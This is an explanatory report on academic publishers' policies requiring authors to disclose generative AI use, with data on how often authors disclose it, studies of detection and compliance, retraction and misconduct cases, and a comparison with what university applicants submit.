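# Disclosing AI use in academic publishing, and whether universities could ask the same of applicants

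## Why journals ask authors about AI, and what applicants send to universities

Disclosing AI use means stating, in or alongside a piece of writing, whether and how generative AI helped produce it. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. In early 2023, academic journals began asking authors to disclose AI use, and the large publishers now have written rules. A disclosure duty is a rule that requires writers to disclose AI use in a text they submit.

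Degree applicants send universities essays, research proposals and samples of academic writing, and the readers have usually never met them. Applicants also have the same AI tools as researchers. Whether universities could borrow the journals' disclosure rule depends first on why journals introduced it.

### How the duty began

In the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, some researchers listed the chatbot as a co-author. Alser and Waisberg (2023), in *Concerns with the Usage of ChatGPT in Academia and Medicine*, counted two such articles in peer-reviewed medical journals and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review). One article, in *Critical Care*, listed ChatGPT as its second author. In March 2023, to comply with the rules of the publisher, Springer Nature, Salvagno, Taccone and Gerli (2023) removed ChatGPT from the author list and rewrote the acknowledgements in *Correction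 to: Can artificial intelligence help for scientific writing?*. They now state that ChatGPT supported the writing, that they modified the text, and that they "assume full responsibility for form and content". Later policies generally also exclude AI from the byline and require authors to disclose its help.

The rule behind that correction came from *Nature*, which Springer Nature publishes. *Can an artificial intelligence chatbot be the author of a scholarly article?* (Lee, 2023) quotes the rule that large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria". The editors reasoned that authors are accountable for their work, and nobody can hold a language model accountable. Under the rule, authors who use one should document this in the Methods section, which explains how the research was done.

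The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a body that advises journal editors, took the same position on 13 February 2023. COPE (2023) stated that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a paper and, because it has no legal standing, cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. Authors who use AI to write, make images, or collect or analyse data must name the tool and explain how they used it. They remain liable for every part of the paper, including the parts the tool produced.

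This argument is about responsibility, not the amount or quality of the machine's text. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must contribute substantially to the research, draft the paper or revise it critically, approve the final version, and agree to answer for its accuracy and integrity. A chatbot might meet the first two conditions but does not meet the last two, as *JoGH policy on the use of artificial intelligence in scholarly manuscripts* (Marušić, 2023) explained when the *Journal of Global Health* adopted the recommendations of the World Association of Medical Editors.

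Lee saw a difficulty in this, because a human name above machine-written text may mislead readers. Springer Nature itself published a book on lithium-ion batteries in 2019 under the name of the algorithm that generated it, Beta Writer, and Lee considered that the honest label. Journals address the problem by naming the people accountable for the work in the byline and having them disclose any AI use in a separate statement.

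Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, give four reasons for the disclosure statement. It assigns credit fairly, gives other researchers what they need to evaluate and reproduce the work, gives investigators a record to start from if something turns out to be wrong, and supports trust by assuring readers that the research met the accepted standards for AI use. The reproducibility reason is open to dispute where AI only helped with the prose, since a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (Lingard, Driessen and Oswald, 2025) quotes one journal editor as saying, "There's nothing reproducible about your interactions with GenAI".

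Resnik and colleagues also answer the objection that such rules are pointless because nobody can reliably tell human text from AI text. They reply that editors could never reliably tell a scientist's prose from a paid technical writer's, yet ghost authorship (leaving the real writer unnamed) was still unacceptable. This is a fair defence of having the norm, but it doesn't show how many people will follow it.

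### Three kinds of rule

Not every journal settled on disclosure, and rules about AI in submitted writing fall into three kinds.

The *Science* family of journals at first banned authors from using any AI-generated text in their papers. NIEHS, a US government research institute, reprinted the policy's wording in March 2023, including the sentence "A violation of this policy constitutes scientific misconduct." The ban lasted less than a year. In November 2023 the journals began allowing AI-written text and figures on condition that authors acknowledge and explain them, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023).

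The second kind, permission with disclosure, is now the usual rule for research papers. The third, permission without disclosure, typically covers small corrections. Under Springer Nature's policy *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, authors do not have to declare what the publisher calls AI-assisted copy editing.

Publishers draw the line between these last two in different places. Polar Research's *LLMs (such as ChatGPT) and other artificial intelligence tools* exempts spelling and grammar corrections and the use of AI to make an author's own text more concise. Yan, Glickman and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Publishing*, from a panel of journal editors, that Wiley exempts basic spelling and grammar but requires disclosure when AI substantially edits or translates any part of a manuscript. An author who asks a chatbot to tighten three loose pages may therefore have to disclose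 it to Wiley but not to *Polar Research*.

A single journal can also require disclosure for some uses of AI and forbid others. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) permits AI in research and in preparing a manuscript if authors disclose it fully. It forbids using AI to draft opinion articles, letters and replies to peer reviewers. A plausible reason is that readers value an opinion article partly because of whose opinion it is, which is much less true of a table of trial results.

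### The parts of a disclosure duty

A disclosure duty has four parts: a trigger, required content, a reader and a consequence. The trigger is the kind or amount of AI use that must be disclosed. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, compared the policies of 11 major publishers and found broad agreement at the extremes. Using AI for grammar, style or basic editing usually requires no statement, but using it to generate text, code, tables, images or ideas does.

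Cases in the middle are harder to judge. Lingard and colleagues interviewed 18 editors, most of them at journals on the education of health professionals. All of them thought that authors must disclose substantial use, but they defined "substantial" differently, and one called the distinction "a very gray line". Authors also find the line hard to draw. In a discussion that Ahmetoglu and colleagues organised, a professor of sports and health said that she asked AI only to improve her language and that "it would never cross my mind to declare that". She later remembered that she had also let it write titles.

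Most of the editors Lingard and colleagues interviewed expected a disclosure to name the tool, describe the task it performed, and state that the authors take responsibility for the result. Many publishers also ask for the tool's version and the parts of the paper it affected. JAMA asks for the developer and the date of use as well.

Authors cannot always give such detail. At the panel that Yan and colleagues describe, an audience member said they had consulted many models over roughly a hundred exchanges and could no longer reconstruct which had contributed what. Paul Albert, an editor of *Statistics in Medicine*, advised openly reporting that broad pattern instead of trying to reconstruct each contribution. Even in simpler cases, an honest statement can be wrong because memory is unreliable. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people, one week after writing with AI, often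 misremembered which ideas and sentences had been their own.

It also matters who reads the statement. A note in the Methods section reaches everyone who reads the paper, while a box on the submission form may reach only the editor. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, wants authors to report every use to the editors, and readers to see only the uses that could affect the science. Nearly half of the editors Lingard and colleagues interviewed did not know how their own submission system asked about AI use, and most believed that peer reviewers, the outside experts who assess a paper, never see the answer.

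The last part of these rules is the penalty for breaking them. *Science* at first treated violations as misconduct, the most serious sanction available, and under its revised rules editors may decline a manuscript if its authors used AI inappropriately. *Polar Research* rejects papers with references invented by AI and does not reconsider them unless the authors can show that the references are real. An editor can check a reference by looking it up, but undisclosed AI use is much harder to prove. "There is no proof in any sense", one academic told Ahmetoglu and colleagues, and the editors on the panel could not name a reliable method of detection either.

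Perhaps as a result, few authors disclose anything. Ahmetoglu and colleagues examined 100 recent papers from selective journals and found two statements about AI use, one of them a declaration that the authors had used none. They also cite a 2024 survey in which 81% of 816 researchers reported using AI in their work. Much of that use probably fell below the threshold for disclosure, and some of the 100 papers may have involved no AI, so the difference doesn't measure rule-breaking.

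### The older duty to declare conflicts of interest

Journals had asked authors for disclosures before. In 1984 Arnold Relman, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, asked authors to acknowledge their funding and any business ties relevant to their research. *Forty years of changes in scientific publishing* (Bauchner, 2026) begins its history of the period with that request and ends with generative AI. According to ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, a conflict of interest can arise when a secondary interest, such as money, may influence professional judgement about a primary one, such as the welfare of patients.

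Disclosing AI use works much like disclosing a conflict of interest. A researcher who has accepted fees from a drug company may still publish. The researcher declares the fees, and readers decide how far to discount the findings.

The older duty also carried a stigma, because authors worried that readers would take any entry on the form as a sign of wrongdoing. *A disclosure form for work submitted to medical journals* (Taichman, Backus et al., 2020) therefore proposed dropping the words "Potential Conflicts of Interest" from the title of the ICMJE's form. The proposed form also gave authors a checklist of relationships and activities instead of asking them to judge what might count as a conflict. Many AI policies still leave the equivalent judgement, whether a use was substantial, to the author. Disclosing AI use carries a similar stigma. One editor told Lingard and colleagues that the journal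 promised authors that ticking the AI box would not affect the decision, yet the editor had seen colleagues single out papers for discussion because of it: "we're talking out of both sides of our mouth".

The comparison with financial disclosure fails because AI use is harder to verify. A company that pays a consulting fee has records of it, which an outsider can sometimes find years later. When an author uses AI, the only trace may be a chat history that nobody else can open. A duty to declare AI use therefore relies more heavily on the honesty of the person declaring it.

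### What applicants send

University applicants write three main kinds of document that raise the same question. Requirements vary by country, university and subject, so the lengths below are typical.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Typical length | What the reader tries to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal statement | Applicants at all levels, including most school-leavers who apply to selective universities in the United States and Britain | Admissions officers, and in Britain often academics in the subject | Up to 650 words for the main US college essay; up to 4,000 characters in Britain | Experience, motives and character; in Britain, mostly interest in the subject and preparation for it |
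| Research plan | Applicants for doctorates and research master's degrees | Academics in the department, including possible supervisors | One to five pages | Whether the applicant can find a good question, knows the field and can choose a workable method |
| Writing sample | Applicants for graduate study, mainly in the humanities and social sciences | Academics on the admissions committee | Ten to 25 pages, often a seminar paper or thesis chapter | How the applicant argues, handles evidence and writes |

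Of these, the research plan looks most like a journal submission. It makes claims about earlier research that a specialist can check, and a supervisor may care whether the project would work. But doctoral students often change their projects after they arrive, so the plan also tests whether the applicant can plan research. A writing sample may even be a published article, but the committee reads it mainly to see what the applicant can do, and a correct conclusion will not help much if someone else did the thinking. The personal statement is least like a scientific paper. It reports no findings to reproduce, and often only the applicant knows whether its story is true.

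Applicants have always had outside help with these documents. Teachers correct drafts, parents make suggestions, supervisors comment on thesis chapters, and some families pay consultants, so readers have had to guess how much of the text was the applicant's own.

Minge Xie, another editor on the panel that Yan and colleagues describe, argued that journals cannot reliably police AI use and should judge the finished scholarship on its merits, provided that authors are open about their methods and the intellectual work is theirs. A journal can take that view because its readers mainly need the paper to be sound and someone to be accountable for it. A university reads an essay for evidence about the applicant, to help it decide whom to admit, so it is unclear whether a disclosure requirement would serve it as well.

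## Medical journals: a question put to every author at submission

Published papers rarely mention AI use, but many medical journals now ask every author about it at submission. Researchers have counted the answers at two large publishers, BMJ Group and JAMA Network.

### What ICMJE requires

ICMJE (2026) announced in January that its recommendations now include a separate section on AI, Section V. It gives principles for everyone involved in publishing, then rules for authors, reviewers and editors.

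ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used tools such as chatbots or image generators to produce the work. Authors who did should describe how in the cover letter and, where applicable, in the manuscript. Because every author has to answer the question, one who used AI can hide it only by giving a false answer. If a journal asked only for a statement in the paper, that author could say nothing and look the same as one who had not used AI.

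Where authors should disclose AI use in a manuscript depends on what the AI did. SAMA Journals' *Use of AI policy*, from a South African publisher, quotes ICMJE's instruction to describe writing assistance in the acknowledgements. Universitas Gadjah Mada's *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, from Indonesia, includes the other half of the instruction, which is that authors who used AI to collect data, analyse it or make figures should describe this in the methods.

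ICMJE asks for little detail. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which opens Section V, says users should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. JAMA Network still asks for more in its guidance of August 2026, according to RheumNow, a rheumatology news site. Roy Perlis, who edits the network's AI publication, and his colleagues gave a short example of a disclosure in their own study of AI disclosures. They reported that they had used the language model Llama 3.3 on 13 June 2025 to sort authors' answers into categories, and that Perlis took responsibility for the result.

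ICMJE is less clear about small corrections. Its *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* describes AI spell-checking and grammar correction as generally acceptable, but tells editors to consider AI-generated content in the context of the work. An acceptable use may still need disclosure, though an author could easily assume otherwise. Section V has no exemption for grammar tools like the one Springer Nature gives for copy editing.

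Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, peer reviewers must also tell the journal if AI helped with a review. They must follow the journal's AI policy or ask permission before using AI, and they must keep the manuscript confidential. Editors should not upload manuscripts to systems that cannot guarantee confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree. Journals that use AI for copy editing should tell authors so.

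Medical journals agree on disclosure much more than on what authors may do with AI. In *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*, a cross-sectional analysis, 96 of the 97 journals that mention AI require authors to disclose its use. In *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals*, the figure is 79 of 84. But 77 of the neurology journals allow AI to generate content, compared with 22 of the endocrinology journals.

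### How many authors say yes

BMJ Group made its questions about AI mandatory in April 2024. In its policy, *AI use*, the group defines AI to include any technology that uses machine learning, and asks authors what they used, why and how. In *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026) examined 25,114 research manuscripts submitted to 49 of the group's journals and found that 5.7% disclosed AI use.

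JAMA Network began asking authors about AI use in August 2023. According to *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, the questions covered AI used to create a manuscript or to help create or edit it. The researchers first counted 2,257 disclosures among 82,829 manuscripts, or 2.7%. In January 2026 they published a longer count, with a rate of 3.3%. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reprints a news report that covers this study alongside BMJ's.

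| | BMJ Group | JAMA Network |
|---|---|---|
| Journals | 49 | 13 |
| Period | 8 April to 6 November 2024 | 29 August 2023 to 31 October 2025 |
| Manuscripts | 25,114 | More than 105,000 |
| Disclosed AI use | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| Change over the period | 4.5% to 7.3% | 1.71% to 5.97% |
| Disclosures that mention improving or correcting language | 87% | 68% |

The rates rose at both publishers, which may mean that more authors used AI, that more of them understood the question, or both.

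ChatGPT was the most common tool at both publishers, but almost a third of the authors who disclosed AI use to BMJ did not name the tool. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, a peer review congress abstract by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, lists less common purposes, including translation (7.5% of disclosures), generating data and output (6.1%), and literature searches (3.4%). Authors disclosed help with computer code in only 15 of 25,114 manuscripts. That looks too low, because chatbots were already popular with programmers in 2024 and medical studies often depend on statistical code.

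At JAMA Network, corresponding authors (those who handle the submission) in countries where English is not an official language disclosed AI use more often than those elsewhere. Authors from Taiwan had the highest rate in the first count, 7.2%. At BMJ, authors in Oceania were the least likely to disclose. Authors mainly said they used AI for help with language, which fits these differences, but authors in some countries may also be more willing to disclose it.

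Opinion pieces and letters to JAMA Network journals were also more likely to come with a disclosure than reports of original research. JAMA Network bars AI from such pieces, so an author who discloses it there admits to breaking a rule, and a fall in the disclosure rate would not show that authors had stopped using AI. Peer reviewers may already be leaving their AI use undisclosed for this reason. They disclosed it most often at *JAMA Network Open*, where only 0.9% did so, and Perlis and colleagues suggest that guidance against such use may explain the low figures.

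Disclosure is also rare in published medical education articles. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* covers 2,762 articles from 24 journals, including 2,046 that reported empirical research. Only 51 of the empirical articles (2.5%) contained a disclosure statement, and 24 of those appeared in one journal, *BMC Medical Education*. Nine journals that published empirical research had none. Guidance alone does not produce many statements. *Academic Medicine* had guidance, but only two of its 135 empirical articles contained a statement. Physics World reports an even lower rate across the sciences, with only 76 of 75,000 papers in one study disclosing the use of AI writing tools.

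### Why surveys find far more AI use

In their 2026 letter, AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7% with earlier estimates of AI use that range from 28% to 76%. Their congress abstract gives a range of 50% to 76%, citing surveys by Oxford University Press and Elsevier. The 5.7% and these estimates count different things, so the difference between them does not measure concealment.

AI use can look lower on submission forms than in surveys because the forms count manuscripts rather than researchers. Suppose 100 researchers each submit ten papers in a year, and 60 of them use AI on two papers each. A survey would find that 60% of researchers use AI, but the forms, if answered truthfully, would show AI use in 12% of papers. Surveys of general use may also include tasks that never reach a manuscript, such as preparing a lecture or summarising an article for one's own use.

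Authors also disagree about which uses of AI need disclosure. Most of those who answered yes had used AI to improve their writing, so they evidently thought that editing needed disclosure. Others may have done the same and answered no. When a reader named Mahajan wrote to *JAMA* that researchers had not agreed on what appropriate AI use means, *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions—Reply* responded that authors may differ over which uses they should disclose. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points to the line that many journals draw between checking grammar and editing, which a single request to a chatbot can cross.

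The data suggest that the forms miss some AI use. Manuscripts in the BMJ study had almost nine authors on average, but one person submits the manuscript and answers the question, and that person may not know whether the others used AI. If each author had the same chance of using AI, papers with more authors would involve it more often. However, the odds of disclosure fell by 1% for each additional author. This is weak evidence, because large teams may include more fluent writers and need less help.

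Perlis told the news site MedPage Today that AI use was "absolutely underreported", and the BMJ team suggested that authors either leave it out deliberately or are unsure what to declare. They are probably right that authors underreport, but the extent is unknown because neither study could compare authors' answers with their actual AI use.

Matsubara notes that journals rarely explain how they evaluate a disclosure, so some authors may also fear that a polished manuscript will score lower if AI helped to polish it. In the JAMA Network figures, manuscripts that editors rejected, or authors withdrew, before peer review were more likely to include a disclosure than manuscripts that editors accepted or sent back for revision. This does not show that disclosure caused any rejections, because authors who need help with English may also have less money for research or less experience of what these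 journals publish.

### What editors do with the answer

When authors declare AI use, BMJ's editors consider whether the use was suitable and may ask for more information, which they can keep for internal use or have the authors publish. BMJ also suggests that authors consider supplying a summary of what they gave the tool, what it returned and how they checked it. Editors can reject a manuscript for an inadequate declaration or for how the authors used AI.

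Editors learn very little from a "no". ICMJE warns them that authors may not disclose AI use even when asked. BMJ reserves the right to screen papers, before or after publication, with tools that help identify AI-generated content. Perlis said "We simply have to trust authors to be honest", as journals do with other parts of a submission. He also thought the question was useful even if the answers aren't checked, because it makes authors consider, at least for a moment, that they are responsible for the whole article.

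ICMJE states that failing to disclose AI use may require corrective action and, in some circumstances, may count as misconduct. Since January, the list of offences in ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* has referred to the AI rules alongside plagiarism and data fabrication, while noting that these practices are not equivalent and that each case needs its own assessment. An editor who receives an allegation should follow procedures such as COPE's and consider informing the author's institution and funders. If an investigation proves misconduct, the editor should retract the article, which formally withdraws it but leaves it in the public record with a clear label. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE's 2025 guidelines name undisclosed AI involvement as a form of misrepresentation that justifies retraction.

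Between 1 January and 10 February 2025, the Springer Nature journal *Neurosurgical Review* retracted 129 commentaries and letters, according to Retraction Watch's *As Springer Nature journal clears AI papers, one university’s retractions rise drastically* (2025). Of these, 87 came from researchers at one Indian institution, Saveetha University. The notices cited many submissions in a short time and "strong indications" that a language model had generated the text without proper disclosure. One author, Sivakamavalli Jeyachandran, objected that journals should retract papers for fabricated data or plagiarism, not for "procedural oversights" that leave the scientific record intact.

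His objection has some force for a single accurate paper whose author forgot to disclose AI use in the acknowledgements. It is weaker here because he and one colleague had written 35 of the retracted commentaries, which gave the publisher reason to doubt that readers were getting an expert's own judgement. The journal has since also withdrawn a systematic review of robot-assisted surgery for brain haemorrhage on the same grounds, and both authors disagreed (*Retraction Note*, 2026).

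The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a much smaller item on 29 April 2026, 11 days after publishing it: a photograph of black casts from the airways of a man injured in a forest fire. A commenter on PubPeer, a site where readers discuss published papers, had noticed that the numbers on the measuring tape in the photograph were out of order. In Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026), one author explains that they had used AI to straighten the tape and had changed no clinical information. They told the journal that they had not known its policies on image manipulation. According to Futurism's *Not Following the Rulers*, the journal requires authors to disclose the use of image generators "at submission".

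A flood of similar commentaries exposed the authors at one journal, and a scrambled ruler exposed them at the other. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) collected examples of papers that appear to contain undeclared AI text, recognised mainly by phrases typical of chatbots. An author who deletes those phrases is much harder to catch. Neither retraction rested solely on a false answer to the submission question. A public case that did would be hard to find, because journals do not normally publish the answers, and outsiders are unlikely to hear of it if an editor rejects a manuscript over a false one.

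## Elsevier's rule, and a study of 5,114 journals

Elsevier, one of the largest academic publishers, requires authors to disclose AI use in the article itself, so outsiders can count the disclosures, which they cannot do with answers on a submission form. Two researchers at Peking University counted disclosures in journals from many publishers and found very few.

### What Elsevier requires

Elsevier last updated its *Generative AI policies for journals* in June 2026. Authors may use AI to summarise literature, look for research gaps, generate ideas, organise their material and improve their language, as long as they check the output and the paper still presents their own analysis. Authors who do so must add a separate declaration immediately before the references, and Elsevier prints it with the article. In the two sentences Elsevier suggests, authors name the tool and their reason for using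 it, then state that they reviewed and edited the output as needed and take full responsibility for the article.

| What the author used AI for | Where the author must disclose it |
|---|---|
| Checking spelling, grammar or punctuation | Nowhere |
| Accessibility, through specialist technology for disabled people | Nowhere |
| Restructuring sentences or reorganising a passage | Declaration before the references |
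| Translating the author's own text | Declaration before the references |
| Selecting or generating references | Declaration before the references |
| Drawing a flow chart or similar diagram | Image caption and declaration |
| Writing code or analysing data for the research | Methods section |
| Creating or altering images of research results, such as scans | Not allowed |

Elsevier requires authors to disclose AI editing that makes "substantive changes to sentence structure or organization of a part of the text". Zhang (2026), explaining the rule on Elsevier's behalf in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, also includes changes to content. This addition matters because a chatbot can turn a cautious claim into a bold one by replacing a single verb.

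Authors must describe AI that forms part of the research in the Methods section, giving the tool's name, version and developer and enough detail for other researchers to repeat the work. The declaration about the writing needs much less detail, and readers may not learn much from it. "The authors used ChatGPT in order to improve readability" would be true whether ChatGPT had smoothed three awkward sentences or rewritten the whole discussion. The preprint *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) describes 80 recent articles, chosen partly because they seemed likely to involve AI. Only 14 contained a disclosure, and eight of those were too vague to show what the AI had contributed.

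Elsevier also advises authors to keep a private record of the tools and models they used. It suggests saving prompts and outputs, along with tracked changes or annotated drafts that show how the authors revised the text. Editors may ask to see this record. Such an audit trail would help an honest author answer a suspicious editor, though authors could leave out anything they wanted to hide. Elsevier warns that invented references may lead to rejection, but its policy sets no penalty for a missing declaration.

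Wiley's disclosure rule is much the same as Elsevier's. Springer Nature's exemption for AI-assisted copy editing may be wider. An author who uses a chatbot to polish the wording of a whole paper may have to declare it to Elsevier but not to Springer Nature.

*Artivate*'s "New Generative AI policy" (2026) requires everyone who submits to the journal, which covers entrepreneurship in the arts, to state whether they used generative AI. Authors whose use affected the text, structure, figures or analysis must also add a declaration before the references. Like the medical journals that ask at submission, *Artivate* gets an answer from every author, whereas an Elsevier author can leave the declaration out.

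### Most leading journals now have a rule

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined the AI policies of 5,114 journals, all among the most-cited quarter of journals in their subjects. They used two language models to sort the policies and settled disagreements between the models by hand. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in February 2026.

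In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no policy on AI in authors' writing, and 27 banned it. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of those with a ban, would not consider papers generated with AI. Only two journals allowed AI without requiring disclosure. One of them, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, said it did not ask for disclosure because its office could not screen for AI use consistently. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, bringing the share that did to about 85%.

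He and Bu then tested whether the policies had slowed the spread of AI writing. To do this, they estimated how much AI text appeared in groups of the journals' papers, not in individual papers.

The method relies on word frequencies. Suppose that human authors use the adjective "pivotal" in 1% of abstracts (the summaries at the head of papers), and that a chatbot uses it in 11% of the abstracts it writes. If "pivotal" appears in 3% of a month's abstracts, the month looks like a mixture of 80% human and 20% AI text, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. He and Bu did the same with all the adjectives at once. For each word *w*, let *P(w)* be its frequency in human text and *Q(w)* its frequency in AI text. The model is then

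observed frequency of *w* = (1 − α) × *P(w)* + α × *Q(w)*

and the estimate is the value of α that makes the observed words most probable. This technique is called maximum likelihood estimation. It can give a fair figure for a million abstracts without identifying the author of any one of them, whereas an AI detector applied to a single text has far fewer words to go on. The estimate will be too high if human authors have picked up the chatbots' favourite words, or if the human baseline does not fit formulaic technical prose or the English of non-native speakers.

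He and Bu checked the result against a list of 110 typical AI words, against the growth in unusual words since 2021 and 2022, and against the AI detector ZeroGPT, which they ran on 30 abstracts from each month. The correlations with their main estimate were 0.94, 0.98 and 0.66. These checks are better evidence of the trend than of the level, because all of the measures rose after ChatGPT's release and would correlate strongly even if one of them were double the true amount of AI text.

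Estimated AI text rose at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. The average monthly growth rate, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.042 in journals with a policy and 0.059 in the others, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The comparison has only about 30 monthly figures for each group, so it could have missed a moderate effect. He and Bu also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so a journal that introduced one in December 2024 would count as having a policy for the whole period.

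Even with perfect dates, this result would not show that disclosure rules had failed. Of the journals that require disclosure, 96.8% expressly allow authors to use AI for writing and editing, so there is little reason to expect less AI text in them. The 27 journals with bans might have shown an effect, but they were too few to analyse separately. He and Bu accept that the policies may really be meant to regulate AI use rather than prevent it. Checking whether authors disclose their AI use would be a better test of the rules.

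### One disclosure for every 40 papers?

He and Bu obtained the full text of 164,579 papers, 75,172 of them published since 2023, to count disclosures of AI use. They used software to search sections such as the methods and acknowledgements for names of AI tools and phrases such as "assisted by". They then used a language model to exclude passages in which AI was part of the research rather than the writing. Of the papers published since 2023, 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed help with writing.

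In early 2023 only 0.01% of papers contained such a disclosure. By the first quarter of 2025 the rate had reached 0.43%. The overall rate of 0.1% is out of date because more than half of the papers were from 2023, when most of the rules were new. The 2025 rate is more relevant but less certain. The sample included only 4,513 papers from that year, so 0.43% represents at most about 19 disclosures.

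He and Bu compared that rate with their estimate of AI text for the same quarter, which must have been about 17%, and got a ratio of roughly 40 to 1. They interpret this as one disclosure for every 40 papers that show statistical evidence of AI use. But the 17% is a share of the pooled text, while the 0.43% is a share of papers. The pool would contain about 17% AI text if one author in six had a chatbot write everything, or if every author had it rewrite one sentence in six. In the second case, every paper would involve AI, and the gap between use and disclosure would be far wider than 40 to 1.

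Other differences make the ratio overstate how often authors broke the rules. The method cannot distinguish sentences polished by AI from sentences generated by it, and many journals do not require authors to disclose light polishing. About 30% of the journals had no policy in January 2025, so their authors had no duty to disclose. A few journals collect the disclosure in the submission system or cover letter, where a search of published papers cannot find it.

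The search may also have missed disclosures that follow Elsevier's template. He and Bu list the patterns their software used to divide papers into sections. The pattern for separate AI statements matches headings in which "AI" comes before "declaration", "statement" or "disclosure", such as "AI declaration". It does not match Elsevier's suggested heading, "Declaration of generative AI and AI-assisted technologies in the manuscript preparation process", because "declaration" comes before "AI". The software could still have found the declaration if it treated the passage as the end of the acknowledgements, which often come just before it. Most of the disclosures He and Bu found were in the acknowledgements, and some of those may have been Elsevier declarations.

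Smaller counts suggest that the search missed some disclosures. Ahmetoglu and colleagues' sample and the medical education articles both gave rates of at least 1%. Those counts cover different subjects and periods, so they can't be used to correct He and Bu's figure, but they show how sensitive the ratio is to the disclosure rate. The same estimate of AI text would give a ratio of about 9 to 1 with a disclosure rate of 2%, and 3 to 1 with the 5.7% that BMJ Group recorded at submission in 2024. Authors probably do disclose much less than the rules require, but 40 to 1 is not a reliable measure of how much less.

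The sample also contains relatively few papers from journals like Elsevier's. He and Bu could download only papers that were free to read, and two-thirds of their full texts came from journals that make more than three-quarters of their articles free. Elsevier's journals as a group make a much smaller share of their articles free, so the count is weak evidence of how well Elsevier's authors follow its rule.

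About 70% of all the journals had an AI policy, and two-thirds of the 76 papers with a disclosure appeared in those journals. If authors disclosed equally often everywhere, roughly 70% of the disclosures would come from journals with a policy, close to the two-thirds that He and Bu found. If a policy doubled the rate of disclosure, the share would be about 82%. The 76 papers are too few to rule out a small effect, and a larger one could be hidden because the dates of the policies are unknown. Still, the result suggests that the particular journal's instructions are not the main reason authors disclose. They may be following their university's advice, or a habit learned at another journal. Some may have written the statement for a journal that required it and left it in after that journal rejected the paper.

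### When undisclosed AI use comes to light

Most papers without a disclosure will never attract attention. When one does, the journal can correct or retract it. *Critical Care* issued a correction in 2023 that moved ChatGPT from the byline to the acknowledgements. COPE accepts undisclosed AI involvement as a reason for retraction, but published cases usually involve another problem too. According to Retraction Watch, an ethics journal retracted a high school student's paper over both AI and manipulation of peer review.

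Universities and national boards can also investigate the author. In Sweden, an anonymous complainant reported Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, on 6 July 2026 over her book *The AI Paradox*. The complainant pointed to six references to sources that did not exist and alleged that AI had generated parts of chapters. The university passed the case to the National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct, as Swedish rules require.

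Dignum denied both charges. PCh24.pl's *Szwecja ma swoją Mróz-Gorgoń* (2026), citing the Polish news agency PAP, reports that she said software had garbled the references during conversion. She said she had used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to polish her English, which is not her first language. She estimated, without counting, that this affected a few sentences in each chapter, at most 10% of the text. The board dismissed the case in September, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert* (2026).

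Her estimate illustrates a difficulty with any disclosure requirement that depends on the amount of AI use. An author who polishes sentences with AI one at a time over months may be able to say only "at most 10%" unless they kept the kind of record Elsevier recommends.

A Danish board reached the opposite result in a case with clearer facts. In May 2025 it unanimously found Hans Bonde, a sports historian at the University of Copenhagen, guilty of misconduct, its first misconduct finding in a case about AI. The introduction to one of his articles contained ten passages with fictitious text and references. B.T.'s *Professor brugte fiktive kilder lavet af kunstig intelligens* (2026) quotes the board's conclusion that he had constructed them with AI through at least gross negligence. Bonde admitted mistakes but denied misconduct, and argued that the passages were too obviously fictional to do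 harm.

Danish rules define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, committed deliberately or through gross negligence. The board could therefore act on the invented sources without deciding whether Bonde should have disclosed using AI. If he had used it just as heavily but checked every reference, the definition would have been much harder to apply.

Cases over invented references are likely to become more common. The share of articles by scientists in the Netherlands that cite non-existent publications has risen sevenfold since ChatGPT arrived, according to *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026) in Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site. The head of the Swedish board's secretariat also told reporters that it was seeing more cases involving references.

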